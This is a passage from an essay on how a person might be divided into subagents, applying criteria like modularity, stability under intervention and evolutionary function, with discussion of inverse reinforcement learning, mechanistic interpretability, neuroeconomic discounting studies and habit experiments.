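More behavioural data helps in ordinary cases. A short description that fits a hundred of Ana's lunches may fail on the next hundred, and a better one can then replace it. If the planner is known, watching a person in several environments also helps. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that when the environments work differently enough from one another, what an observer learns about rewards carries over to new environments, even if the exact reward remains unknown.

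But Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy, so there is no more behaviour to collect, and all the degenerate and reversed pairs still fit. They suggest that examining the algorithm that produces the choices could sometimes distinguish two accounts that fit the same choices.

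## Separate mechanisms in the brain

One criterion for dividing a person into subagents is modularity, the degree to which parts of a mechanism work, and can be changed, independently of one another. Examining Ana's brain might show which division to choose when her behaviour can't. A spring clock and a battery clock can show the same time all day, but anyone who opens the back can tell them apart. Ana's choices also come from a mechanism with some structure, whether or not an observer could infer it from the choices. If one set of brain processes makes her want a cigarette after a tense call, and a largely separate set makes her throw the packet away, that seems a good reason to divide her into a craver and a planner. This reason wouldn't depend on which description of her is shortest, or on the language used to write it.

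### Finding the parts

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of what makes something a part of a system in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them, which are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms. The rooms barely affect each other over a short time, and over a long time they do so only through their average temperatures.

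Simon also pointed out that in a chart of who talks to whom in a society, families and villages would show up as clusters of people who talk to each other often. One could chart the processes in a person's brain the same way. The invented numbers below show how strongly a change in one of Ana's processes affects another.

| | Stress | Craving | Foresight | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | – | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
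| Craving | 0.80 | – | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Foresight | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 |
| Resolve | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | – |

The six interactions add up to 1.8. If we group stress with craving and foresight with resolve, only 17% of that total crosses between the groups. Every other division of the four processes into two groups leaves at least 47% crossing. One division is therefore clearly best for this matrix, whereas Ana's probabilities of smoking, walking and staying at her desk could be split in infinitely many ways. If all six interactions were 0.3, there would be no good division by this method, because splitting off any one process would do as well as splitting off any other.

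Simon expected to find clusters in anything complicated, because complex things should evolve much more easily if they have stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus has to start again whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces and then joins them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a piece is added, Tempus finishes about one watch in every 23,000 he starts, while Hora finishes about nine units in ten.

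However, Simon thought that such systems have parts at several levels. Bodies divide into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, so a full matrix for Ana's brain would probably show clusters of neurons inside clusters of regions. It wouldn't show which level is right for counting subagents. The clusters could also depend on the timescale. Stress may barely affect Ana's foresight during one phone call but affect it a lot over a bad year.

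Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test in 2007 for what belongs to a mechanism. Under his mutual manipulability account, a component belongs to the mechanism for an activity if it is part of the thing that performs the activity, changing the component changes the activity, and changing the activity changes the component. The test excludes Ana's sweaty palms from the mechanism of her craving, because a tense call might make them sweat, but drying them won't stop the craving. It also excludes the part of her brainstem that keeps her awake. Shutting that part down would stop the craving, along with everything else, but setting off a craving doesn't switch it on.

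Experiments that change things in both directions face an objection that Baumgartner and Casini raised in 2017, which The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises. An ideal intervention changes one variable without directly changing the other, and this is impossible when one is part of the other. In reply, Craver, Glennan and Povich reworked the test as a guide to evidence in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). They argue that something is a component because it lies causally between the activity's beginning and its end, and that a matched set of experiments in both directions is how one finds this out. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism of the original test decisive and examine its replacement. Neither side doubts that neuroscientists should do the experiments,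 and the dispute is mainly about what they prove.

### One valuation system or two

Ana's division into a planner and a craver closely resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model from economics. In this model, a reward worth u if received today is worth βδᵗu if received after a delay of t days, where β and δ are at most 1. β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, while δ reduces it a little more for each day of waiting. With β at 0.7 and δ very close to 1, a person prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow, because the $11 is worth only about $7.70 to them now. They still prefer $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year, because β reduces the value of both.

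McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) proposed that β and δ come from different parts of the brain. In their proposal, impatience comes from the limbic system, which responds strongly to immediate rewards, and patience comes from the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected areas. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The participants chose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger one at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks. Each participant received the money from one randomly picked choice.

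Several areas, including the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were equally active at every delay, and were more active when the choice was difficult. This second group was more active than the first when participants turned down money that day for a larger sum later, and about as active as the first when participants took the early money.

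This is suggestive, but the lateral areas may not be a patient self. They were active in every choice, even when both rewards were weeks away, and some of them resemble areas that people use for arithmetic. They could be more like a calculator than a planner with aims of its own. Scanning studies of this kind also complete only half of Craver's test, because they vary the choice and measure brain activity. The other half requires studying how lesions or stimulation affect choices.

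The results also have a simpler explanation. A single system that tracks value would be more active when a choice includes money today, because such a choice usually includes an option the person values more. McClure and colleagues tried to rule this out by statistically removing the effect of value, assuming that people discount at a constant 7.5% a week. But if value really falls steeply at first and more slowly later, that assumption understates how much more people value immediate money, and some of the effect of value would remain in the data.

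Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, tested the single-system explanation more directly. They scanned a similarly small group of people choosing between a fixed sum immediately and a larger sum later. From each person's choices, they calculated how quickly money lost value for that person as the delay grew, then checked whether brain activity fell at the same rate. If the supposedly impatient areas belonged to a craver, their activity should have fallen faster than the person's choices implied. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, all on McClure's list of "immediate" areas, tracked the value that the whole person put on the delayed money.

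Most of the later evidence favours Kable and Glimcher. Wang and Monterosso (2025) write in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* that there is "substantial evidence" against two competing systems. Monterosso's laboratory looked for the opposite bias, an excessive response to delayed rewards in the supposedly patient areas, and didn't find that either. The meta-analysis *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024) found that choosing the earlier reward and tracking subjective value involve largely overlapping regions. It found no region consistently linked to choosing the later reward, although this null result is weak evidence.

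The dispute isn't fully settled. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (2015) did not distinguish between the two accounts, because connections within the single system were enough to predict how steeply people discounted, but so were its connections with both of McClure's systems. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026) still describes dual-system theory as a parsimonious explanation of impatience, though the division it refers to is between intuitive and deliberate thinking. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) notes that earlier studies took activity in the reward system as a sign of subjective value without checking whether a different model of the decision would explain that activity better.

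This makes it unlikely that Ana's craver and planner each have their own brain mechanism for valuing things. Dividing her into the two may still be useful, but anyone who prefers that division needs a different reason for it.

### Reading the program

A brain scan gives only a very blurred picture of the brain's mechanisms. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which the mechanisms are perfectly visible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call, which means they compare hands, or fold. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is one of the 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently.

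Alice may have called because she wants money and thinks the odds favour her. Or she may have called because she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and judges from his confidence that he will. These aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each. The money program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half. The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could see which program was running would know what she wanted.

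Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that more hands of poker would also have separated these two programs. If Bob is confident and Alice has terrible cards, she folds under the money program and calls under the love program. A harder case is a program and its sign-reversed version, which agree on every possible hand. Looking inside Alice would show which one she runs, but it is hard to believe that this would tell us whether she likes money. The difference between the two might be like that between a neuron that fires more for better options and one that fires less.

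Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading the program works only if its labels mean what they seem to mean. The love program takes in Bob's behaviour, produces a number that is low when he looks confident, and calls when the number is below one half. The label on that number determines what we conclude about Alice. If the number is her chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is her chance of losing, she wants money and thinks that confident players are bluffing. Confident players usually do have good cards, but this shows that the number is her chance of winning only if we assume that Alice is good at reading people. So even with every line of the program in view, we still have to choose between a strange aim and a mistaken belief.

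Armstrong has since described three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals the agent's policy. White-box access also reveals the algorithm, but without meaningful labels on its parts. Structured white-box access adds those labels, showing, for example, which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

Many algorithms produce the same policy, since one can always add a part that does nothing. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity handles that problem well but fails at the next step, labelling the algorithm's parts. If beliefs and preferences both take in observations and feed into the action selector, one can swap their labels without changing the diagram. One can also enlarge the action selector until it contains nearly everything, leaving only a pair of wires as beliefs and preferences. This labelling is simpler than the sensible one because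 nobody has to specify where the real boundaries are. It is nearly the same as the degenerate account in which Ana wants nothing and just follows her list.

One commenter objected that separate modules usually make a program shorter. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period, and a description that keeps each team's goal separate from its tactics needs only one small change to account for this. Armstrong answered that the modules that do most to shorten a description probably won't be the ones that separate preferences from everything else, though he agreed that the question needs empirical work.

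Another commenter doubted that there has to be a preference module. A robot's preferences might be a function of four internal quantities, and perhaps only an onlooker would ever calculate it. A programmer could add a module that works out the robot's preferences and immediately deletes the answer. Craver's test would exclude this module, since changing it changes nothing the robot does. But if preferences are spread over the whole program, the test can't match them to a single part. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, just as they are a way for people to interpret each other.

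### Looking inside artificial networks

Nobody has full access to a human brain, but researchers have full access to artificial neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs and where in the network it runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's standards single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

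One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It had learned XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit, or subset of the network's neurons and connections, on its own. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of which logic gates its neurons were computing.

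They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each could be running. The standard was close to Craver's, in that changing a step of the algorithm always had to affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 placements that passed, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one. In a larger network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

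A brain might have fewer explanations than these toy networks, for two reasons. First, networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and a brain performs far more than four. Second, the tests are fairly permissive, because a circuit can pass them without accounting for most of what the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out.

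Later work has found the same problem in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a model's behaviour on the same task. There are so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones give nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that searching for a circuit with different but equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models, and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

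How much this matters for subagents depends on whether the competing explanations differ in what is computed or only in where. If Ana's craving could run on either of two sets of neurons, she would have the same craving in both cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports the view that the explanations differ only in where, as it found structurally different circuits that implement identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted also included different algorithms for the same answers. So full access to a mechanism rules out many accounts of what its parts are doing, but present evidence suggests that it doesn't generally leave only one.

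### Modules without aims, and aims without modules

Even if we knew exactly which mechanisms in the brain are separate, dividing a person along those lines might not give the right subagents. As an example of a mechanistic explanation, Méloux and colleagues describe a system that recognises rectangles, in which some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks that there are four right angles. Ana's visual system presumably contains something similar. Her edge detector has no desires, even though it may be far more separate from the rest of her than any craving is.

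The same is true of some models of choice. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) describes one with five brain systems, which represent the options, recall what a gain would be like, compute value, compare the options and move the body. If this model is right, Ana's decision to smoke divides into seeing the packet, remembering the relief, valuing it, comparing it with going without and reaching out her hand. None of these systems has smoking or abstaining as its aim. Modularity therefore has to be combined with a test of whether a part has aims, such as the comparison of agents with devices that Orseau and colleagues proposed.

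Aims can also be spread over many modules. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroeconomics* reports signals of subjective value in several brain regions, so even valuing may not happen in one place. Wang and Monterosso suggest that picturing oneself in hospital can help a person break a bad habit. If Ana's wish to stay healthy works through this kind of imagining, it relies on a network she also uses to remember the past and to daydream. A division by circuitry would put her concern for her health in the same part as her daydreams, and might not count it as a subagent at all, even though it is the clearest example of a lasting aim that she has.

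Conflicts within a single mechanism are probably the most awkward cases for this criterion. If Ana has promised to go to her niece's concert and to cover a colleague's shift on the same evening, she may feel badly torn, but she surely doesn't have separate brain systems for nieces and colleagues. Smoking could be similar. Wang and Monterosso point out that one more cigarette does very little expected harm, all of it far in the future, while the relief is immediate. But people also have preferences about policies, such as being a non-smoker. A single valuation system could prefer smoking when Ana considers just this cigarette, and prefer not smoking when she considers the rest of her life. Her planner and her craver would then be the same system.

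## Parts that persist when something is changed

Ana wants to go to her niece's concert and to help her colleague with a shift. If the colleague no longer needs her, she'll still want to go to the concert, and if the school cancels the concert, she'll still want to help the colleague. That seems a good reason to count the two aims as separate parts of her, whether or not her brain has a separate system for each (it probably doesn't).

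By the stability criterion, a genuine part of a person keeps its aims when circumstances, information or other parts change. This differs from modularity, which concerns how the underlying mechanisms are arranged.

The best argument for stability is that it lets an observer predict new cases. Suppose Ana's employer closes the balcony, and her colleagues start taking their breaks in a no-smoking café. If she contains a craver that wants nicotine, she'll look for somewhere else to smoke. If she has drives for calm and company, she'll probably go to the café. Both predictions depend on an aim staying the same when the balcony closes. If an observer had to revise the aims after every such change, the division would only describe what Ana had already done.

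A stable aim often produces changeable behaviour. A part that wants nicotine will switch to patches if they work better, whereas a mere habit of smoking after tense calls might continue even with cigarettes that contain no nicotine. So an observer who looks only for persistent behaviour may miss the parts that have aims.

### Relationships that survive an intervention

Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that successful explanations rest on invariant generalisations, which stay true under certain sorts of changes. When the ashtray on the balcony is full, Ana has usually smoked a lot that day. But this generalisation fails if someone fills the ashtray with other people's cigarette ends, because that won't make her smoke. The link between tense calls and smoking might hold up better, because if a friend rings her and picks a fight, she'll probably want a cigarette.

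A relationship can also hold under some background conditions and fail under others. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of Samantha, who lives in a deeply racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Having dark skin leads to being unable to read in that society, but it wouldn't in one that educated everyone. A claim that a relationship is invariant therefore has to specify the changes under which it holds.

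### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent, roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues point out that the compression test of Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

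The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, it should switch to going left. A change on a single trial wouldn't test whether the mouse adapts, because the mouse couldn't know about it.

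We can at least imagine running the same test on the division of Ana into a planner and a craver. The planner decides on Sunday whether to throw away the packet, and the craver decides after a tense call whether to smoke.

1. Change how one outcome depends on what Ana does, let her know, and hold everything else fixed, including the other part's way of deciding. For example, give her cigarettes without nicotine, while a flatmate throws away the packet every Sunday whatever Ana would have done. If she lights up less after calls, the craver responds to relief. (Without the flatmate, the planner might change too, because it would have less to guard against.) Then give her a pill that makes smoking harmless. If she would now keep the packet on Sundays, but lights up after calls exactly as before, only the planner responds to health.
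2. Check whether the part cares about an outcome for its own sake, by cutting the outcome off from whatever it leads to. The craver responds to the amount of nicotine in a cigarette, but it should stop responding if nicotine no longer brings relief. Nicotine is then only a means. If the craver still pursues relief when relief no longer leads to a calmer afternoon, relief is one of its aims.
3. Check that the part acts because of its effects, by cutting the action off from all of them. If lighting up did nothing whatever, the craver would have no reason to adjust to changes in how relief works. If it adjusted anyway, something other than the consequences would be driving it, and lighting up wouldn't count as a decision.
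4. Group each decision with the outcomes it responds to for their own sake. Throwing away the packet goes with health and lighting up goes with relief, so Ana contains two agents. If lighting up had responded to health as well, the two groups would have joined and she would be one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions. Two of these are hard to meet with a real person. Every agent has to make the best available choice in every situation, and the experimenter has to be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

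The procedure also assumes that separate agents don't care about the same outcomes. When a human and a robot assistant both try to satisfy the human, it wrongly merges them into one agent. It would also merge two parts of Ana that both wanted her to be healthy but disagreed about whether to quit suddenly or gradually. This is awkward because much of what people call being in two minds is disagreement about how to reach a shared goal.

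The procedure also doesn't show whether a part likes the outcomes it responds to. A mouse that hated cheese and always ran away from it would respond to the same interventions as a mouse that liked cheese, so both would get the same diagram. Watching which way the mouse runs wouldn't show whether it likes cheese either, because of the same sign reversal that made brevity fail as a criterion.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. With all the variables in the model, the procedure finds two agents with different aims. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that pursues reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. They also note that if a real aim is missing from the model, its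 immediate causes will look like aims. If we leave calm and company out of the model of Ana, she will seem to want cigarettes for their own sake, even though they may be a means to calm and company. Much of the disagreement between the planner-and-craver account and the three-drives account therefore depends on which variables the modeller chooses before the test begins.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

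Later work relaxes the requirement that agents always choose the best option. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. For each level of success a system could have at a goal, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level. The score measures how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts what the system does. Ana could therefore have a goal and often fail at it. But because the levels of success include very low ones, a goal and its exact opposite always get the same score under this definition.

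*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses interventions to recover a causal model from an agent's choices. An experimenter mixes two interventions in different proportions and looks for the proportion at which the agent's best choice switches. From enough of these switching points, the experimenter can work out how the variables that matter to the agent affect one another. This could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a strange aim, but the method only works if the agent's choices are close to optimal.

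Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that particular cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More interventions, such as swapping the cheese for something else, can answer some of these questions, but one can always describe the goal more finely, which raises new ones.

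Their other objection applies directly to subagents. If two mice want the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Ana's planner throws away packets because of what it expects the craver to do, so testing either part requires a model of both.

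### Goals and habits in rats

Psychologists have a simpler version of this test, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, then make the reward less attractive. The action is goal-directed if the animal stops working for the reward, and a habit if it carries on.

In one experiment, researchers destroyed the prelimbic cortex in some rats and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex in others, and gave the rest a sham operation. The rats then learned to press one lever for food pellets and another, in a different box, for sugar water. They earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. After training, each rat had an hour to eat or drink as much of one reward as it liked, and then went back to the levers, which no longer delivered anything. The table shows how the 27 rats in the final analysis responded on a lever after having their fill of its reward.

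| | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham operation (10 rats) | pressed less | pressed about as much |
| No prelimbic cortex (10 rats) | pressed about as much | pressed about as much |
| No infralimbic cortex (7 rats) | pressed less | pressed less |

This is a double dissociation. Losing one area left the rats with only habits, and losing the other left them with only goal-directed actions, so the result can't be explained by one kind of action being easier to disrupt. The groups were small, and the statistical test for the whole pattern only just reached significance. Still, it is stronger evidence of two parts than the brain scans of people choosing between sums of money, because when the experimenters removed either part, the other kept working.

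However, only one of these parts is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because the habit doesn't adapt when its effects stop being worth having. If Ana's smoking works the same way, there is no craver with wants of its own, and her friend wouldn't satisfy any part of her by handing back the packet. But Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, the process that formed Ana's habit may well have responded to relief, so the habit together with its history might count as an agent even though the habit alone doesn't.

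The division in rats is also less stable than the table suggests. In an experiment described in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats pressed a lever until it became a habit. Some of them then had a single session with an unexpected reward, sugar instead of grain or grain instead of sugar, and afterward devaluation affected their pressing again. The thesis *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* reports that the prelimbic cortex matters only briefly, while the rat is acquiring a goal-directed action. Sharpe and Killcross (2018) write in *Modulation of Attention and Action in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* that theories of what this part of the brain does differ between tasks with rewards and tasks with unpleasant outcomes.

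### Failures to create habits in people

If people have the same two parts, long practice should make them less sensitive to devaluation too. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. In 2018, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues failed to produce it in any of five experiments with 304 participants in total (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*).

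| Participants | What they did | Training | Odds on an effect of extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 to 1 against |
| 72 | pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 1.4 to 1 in favour |
| 43 | pressed keys for points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 to 1 against |
| 64 | pressed keys for sweets and corn chips | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 to 1 against |
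| 51 | pressed keys for sweets and popcorn | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 to 1 against |

The odds compare how well the data fit with and without an effect of training. In the first experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other signal. The second experiment gave slight support for an effect, but the people with the most training were no more habitual than those with the least. In the fourth, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, but lost interest in a snack just as quickly after eating plenty of it.

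Other laboratories have also failed to repeat the original result. In two of them, most participants hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed instead, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They replaced snacks with money and told 107 participants that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. Extra training again had no effect, and about two thirds of the participants changed their behaviour sharply. Those who changed least tended to still rate the devalued reward as relatively pleasant, and the data from the two earlier studies had a similar pattern.

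In any test of stability, a part can seem to persist because the intervention didn't change what it was meant to change. If Ana goes on smoking after someone tells her that her cigarettes contain no nicotine, she may be smoking out of habit, or she may not have believed them.

There is also evidence that people form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that training through a mobile phone game made people less sensitive to devaluation, and that longer training had more effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also cite experiments in which people showed habits when they had to respond very fast, but acted on their goals when they had more time. Whether an experimenter finds one part or two therefore seems to depend heavily on how much time people have to think. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* reports that making an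 if-then plan broke an automatic response learned over five days in the laboratory, but didn't break unwanted smoking habits. Years of smoking may build something that three days of pressing keys can't.

### Two hemispheres

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some of these split-brain patients, the hands then come into conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They experience this as an annoying misbehaving limb and don't report that another personality has taken control, even though split-brain patients look like the clearest case of two agents in one head.

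Researchers disagree about how far split-brain surgery divides the mind. *An information integration theory of consciousness* holds that each hemisphere has its own private experience after the surgery, although the two still share some information, such as emotional arousal, probably through deeper parts of the brain. *Visual integration across fixation*, which reports two experiments from 2023, concludes instead that the conscious mind stays unified while unconscious processing is split, because patients no longer integrated visual information automatically but could still do so deliberately. *Split-Brain*, a collective review from 2020, found that integration breaks down broadly in perception and attention, but that the control of action seems to remain largely unified. The reviewers thought the evidence was not enough to say whether consciousness is split, and that the answer might lie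 somewhere in between.

Most of this dispute is about experience and information, but subagents need separate aims. Two hemispheres could see different things and still have the same aims, in which case Kenton and colleagues' procedure would tend to merge them, as it merges the human and the robot. A better test would be to change what one hand's actions achieve, let only one hemisphere find out, and see which hand adapts and what it tries to get. Even a clear result would leave it uncertain whether there were two agents before the operation, because an intervention as drastic as cutting the fibres might create a second agent as easily as reveal one.

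### Which changes count

The same problem affects Ana. If we consider only small changes, almost any part will be stable. If only the weather varies, even a supposed part that wants to stand on the balcony at eleven o'clock would count as stable. If we include every possible change, hardly any part survives. Enough alcohol can suspend her concern for her health, and severe brain damage could end her affection for her niece. Her knee-jerk reflex would probably survive both, but it isn't a subagent.

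The number of agents can also depend on the range of changes we consider. Suppose we make smoking twice as harmful in thirty years' time. Ana may still smoke after calls as before. If so, only the planner responds to health, and the test finds two agents. Now suppose a single cigarette would kill her within the hour. She would surely stop, even after a terrible call. Lighting up then responds to health as well, the two groups join, and the test finds one agent with poor foresight. Kenton and colleagues assume in their proof that every intervention is available, including this one, so on their terms the planner and the craver probably aren't separate agents. But that result isn't very informative for someone who wants to help Ana with ordinary cigarettes.

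Questions are also interventions. If a therapist using Internal Family Systems asks Ana what the part of her that smokes is afraid of, she may produce an answer and start to act on it. The part could then be stable from that day on. The hypothetical questions in Armstrong's program carry a similar risk, even though he keeps them short. Direct evidence is hard to find, but the habit experiments suggest that small prompts could matter. De Wit and colleagues reminded their participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference was minor, but they accept that the daily reminders could have kept people acting on their goals.

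One reply is to count only normal or foreseeable changes. Sciences generally do something like this. Physicists assign a spring a stiffness even though it would melt in a furnace. If Ana's friend wants to predict whether she'll smoke at the wedding, the relevant changes are those that might happen before then, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the craver would survive anything except a new job, and there is a 5% chance that Ana will get one before the wedding. Her friend can then safely treat the craver as permanent when making the prediction. Choosing the range of changes this way doesn't seem to involve any view about what is good for Ana.

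It is different if the friend wants to help Ana. In Samantha's society, racism is normal and nobody may foresee its end. Someone who treated racism as fixed could conclude that Samantha can't read because of her skin, and would overlook the schools that turned her away. If we treat Ana's job as fixed, the craver is a lasting part of her that the planner has to keep fighting. If we treat the job as something she could leave, the craver may be little more than a reaction to tense phone calls. The friend can change how likely Ana is to leave, so that likelihood doesn't settle whether to treat the job as fixed. The chance of a new job is 5% if nobody does anything, but it could be far higher if the friend starts looking for one for her. Before deciding which of Ana's parts are stable, the friend has to decide which features of her life are worth trying to change, and that already depends on a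 view about what matters for her.

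## What each part evolved to do

Ana's friend can't say which of her parts are stable without choosing which changes to consider. An evolutionary account uses the circumstances in which human brains evolved. On this account, a brain system counts as a part of the person if natural selection favoured it for doing a particular job, and that job is the part's aim.

The best reason to use evolutionary history is that it distinguishes a part that fails at its task from one that has a different task. A heart that pumps badly is failing at its task, rather than succeeding at another one such as making an irregular noise, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Behaviour alone doesn't give us this distinction. If someone panics in lifts, their fear could be succeeding at keeping them out of lifts, or it could be failing to tell danger from safety. Both explanations fit every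 panic, but only the second fits evolutionary history, since lifts didn't exist for most of it.

Evolutionary history also seems to rule out accounts that swap people's desires and aversions, such as one in which people hate food and eat it by mistake, because it is hard to believe that appetites spread by keeping animals away from food.

### Proper function

A trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the term in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where it covers anything that gets copied because of what earlier copies did, including words and customs. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gives a more strictly biological definition. A trait's function is what earlier traits of that type did to increase the inclusive fitness of the creature's ancestors, which caused selection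 to favour the genes behind the trait. (Inclusive fitness counts a creature's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, weighted by how closely related they are.)

The heart's effects include pumping blood, making a thumping noise and adding weight to the chest. Its function is the effect that helped ancestors with hearts leave more descendants. That effect is pumping, which remains the function even of a heart that has stopped. A trait can also have a function that it rarely achieves. As Millikan pointed out, most sperm never reach an egg, but sperm exist today because a few earlier ones did.

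Nobody can watch a motive evolve, so psychologists look for a close fit between a motive and a problem that our ancestors faced. Griskevicius and Kenrick (2013), in *Fundamental motives*, cite a finding that pregnant women avoid unfamiliar foods most in the first three months, when an infection would harm the foetus most. If the finding is sound, the timing suggests that the avoidance evolved to prevent infection. But thinking of a plausible explanation after seeing the behaviour is much easier than ruling out the alternatives.

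Griskevicius and Kenrick also distinguish a behaviour's proximate cause from its ultimate cause. The proximate cause of bird migration is that the days get shorter. The ultimate cause is that the best places to feed and mate change with the seasons, so birds that moved left more offspring. A bird can respond to the length of the day without knowing what the response is for.

### Seven motives

Griskevicius and Kenrick divide human motivation into seven systems, one for each of seven social problems they think our ancestors had to solve. In their book *The Rational Animal* (2013), they call these systems subselves.

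| Subself | Problem it evolved to solve | Examples of what activates it | Examples of its supposed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | avoiding physical harm | angry faces, darkness, loud noises | taking fewer risks, following the majority |
| Disease avoidance | avoiding infection | coughing, foul smells, dirt | keeping to oneself, refusing used goods |
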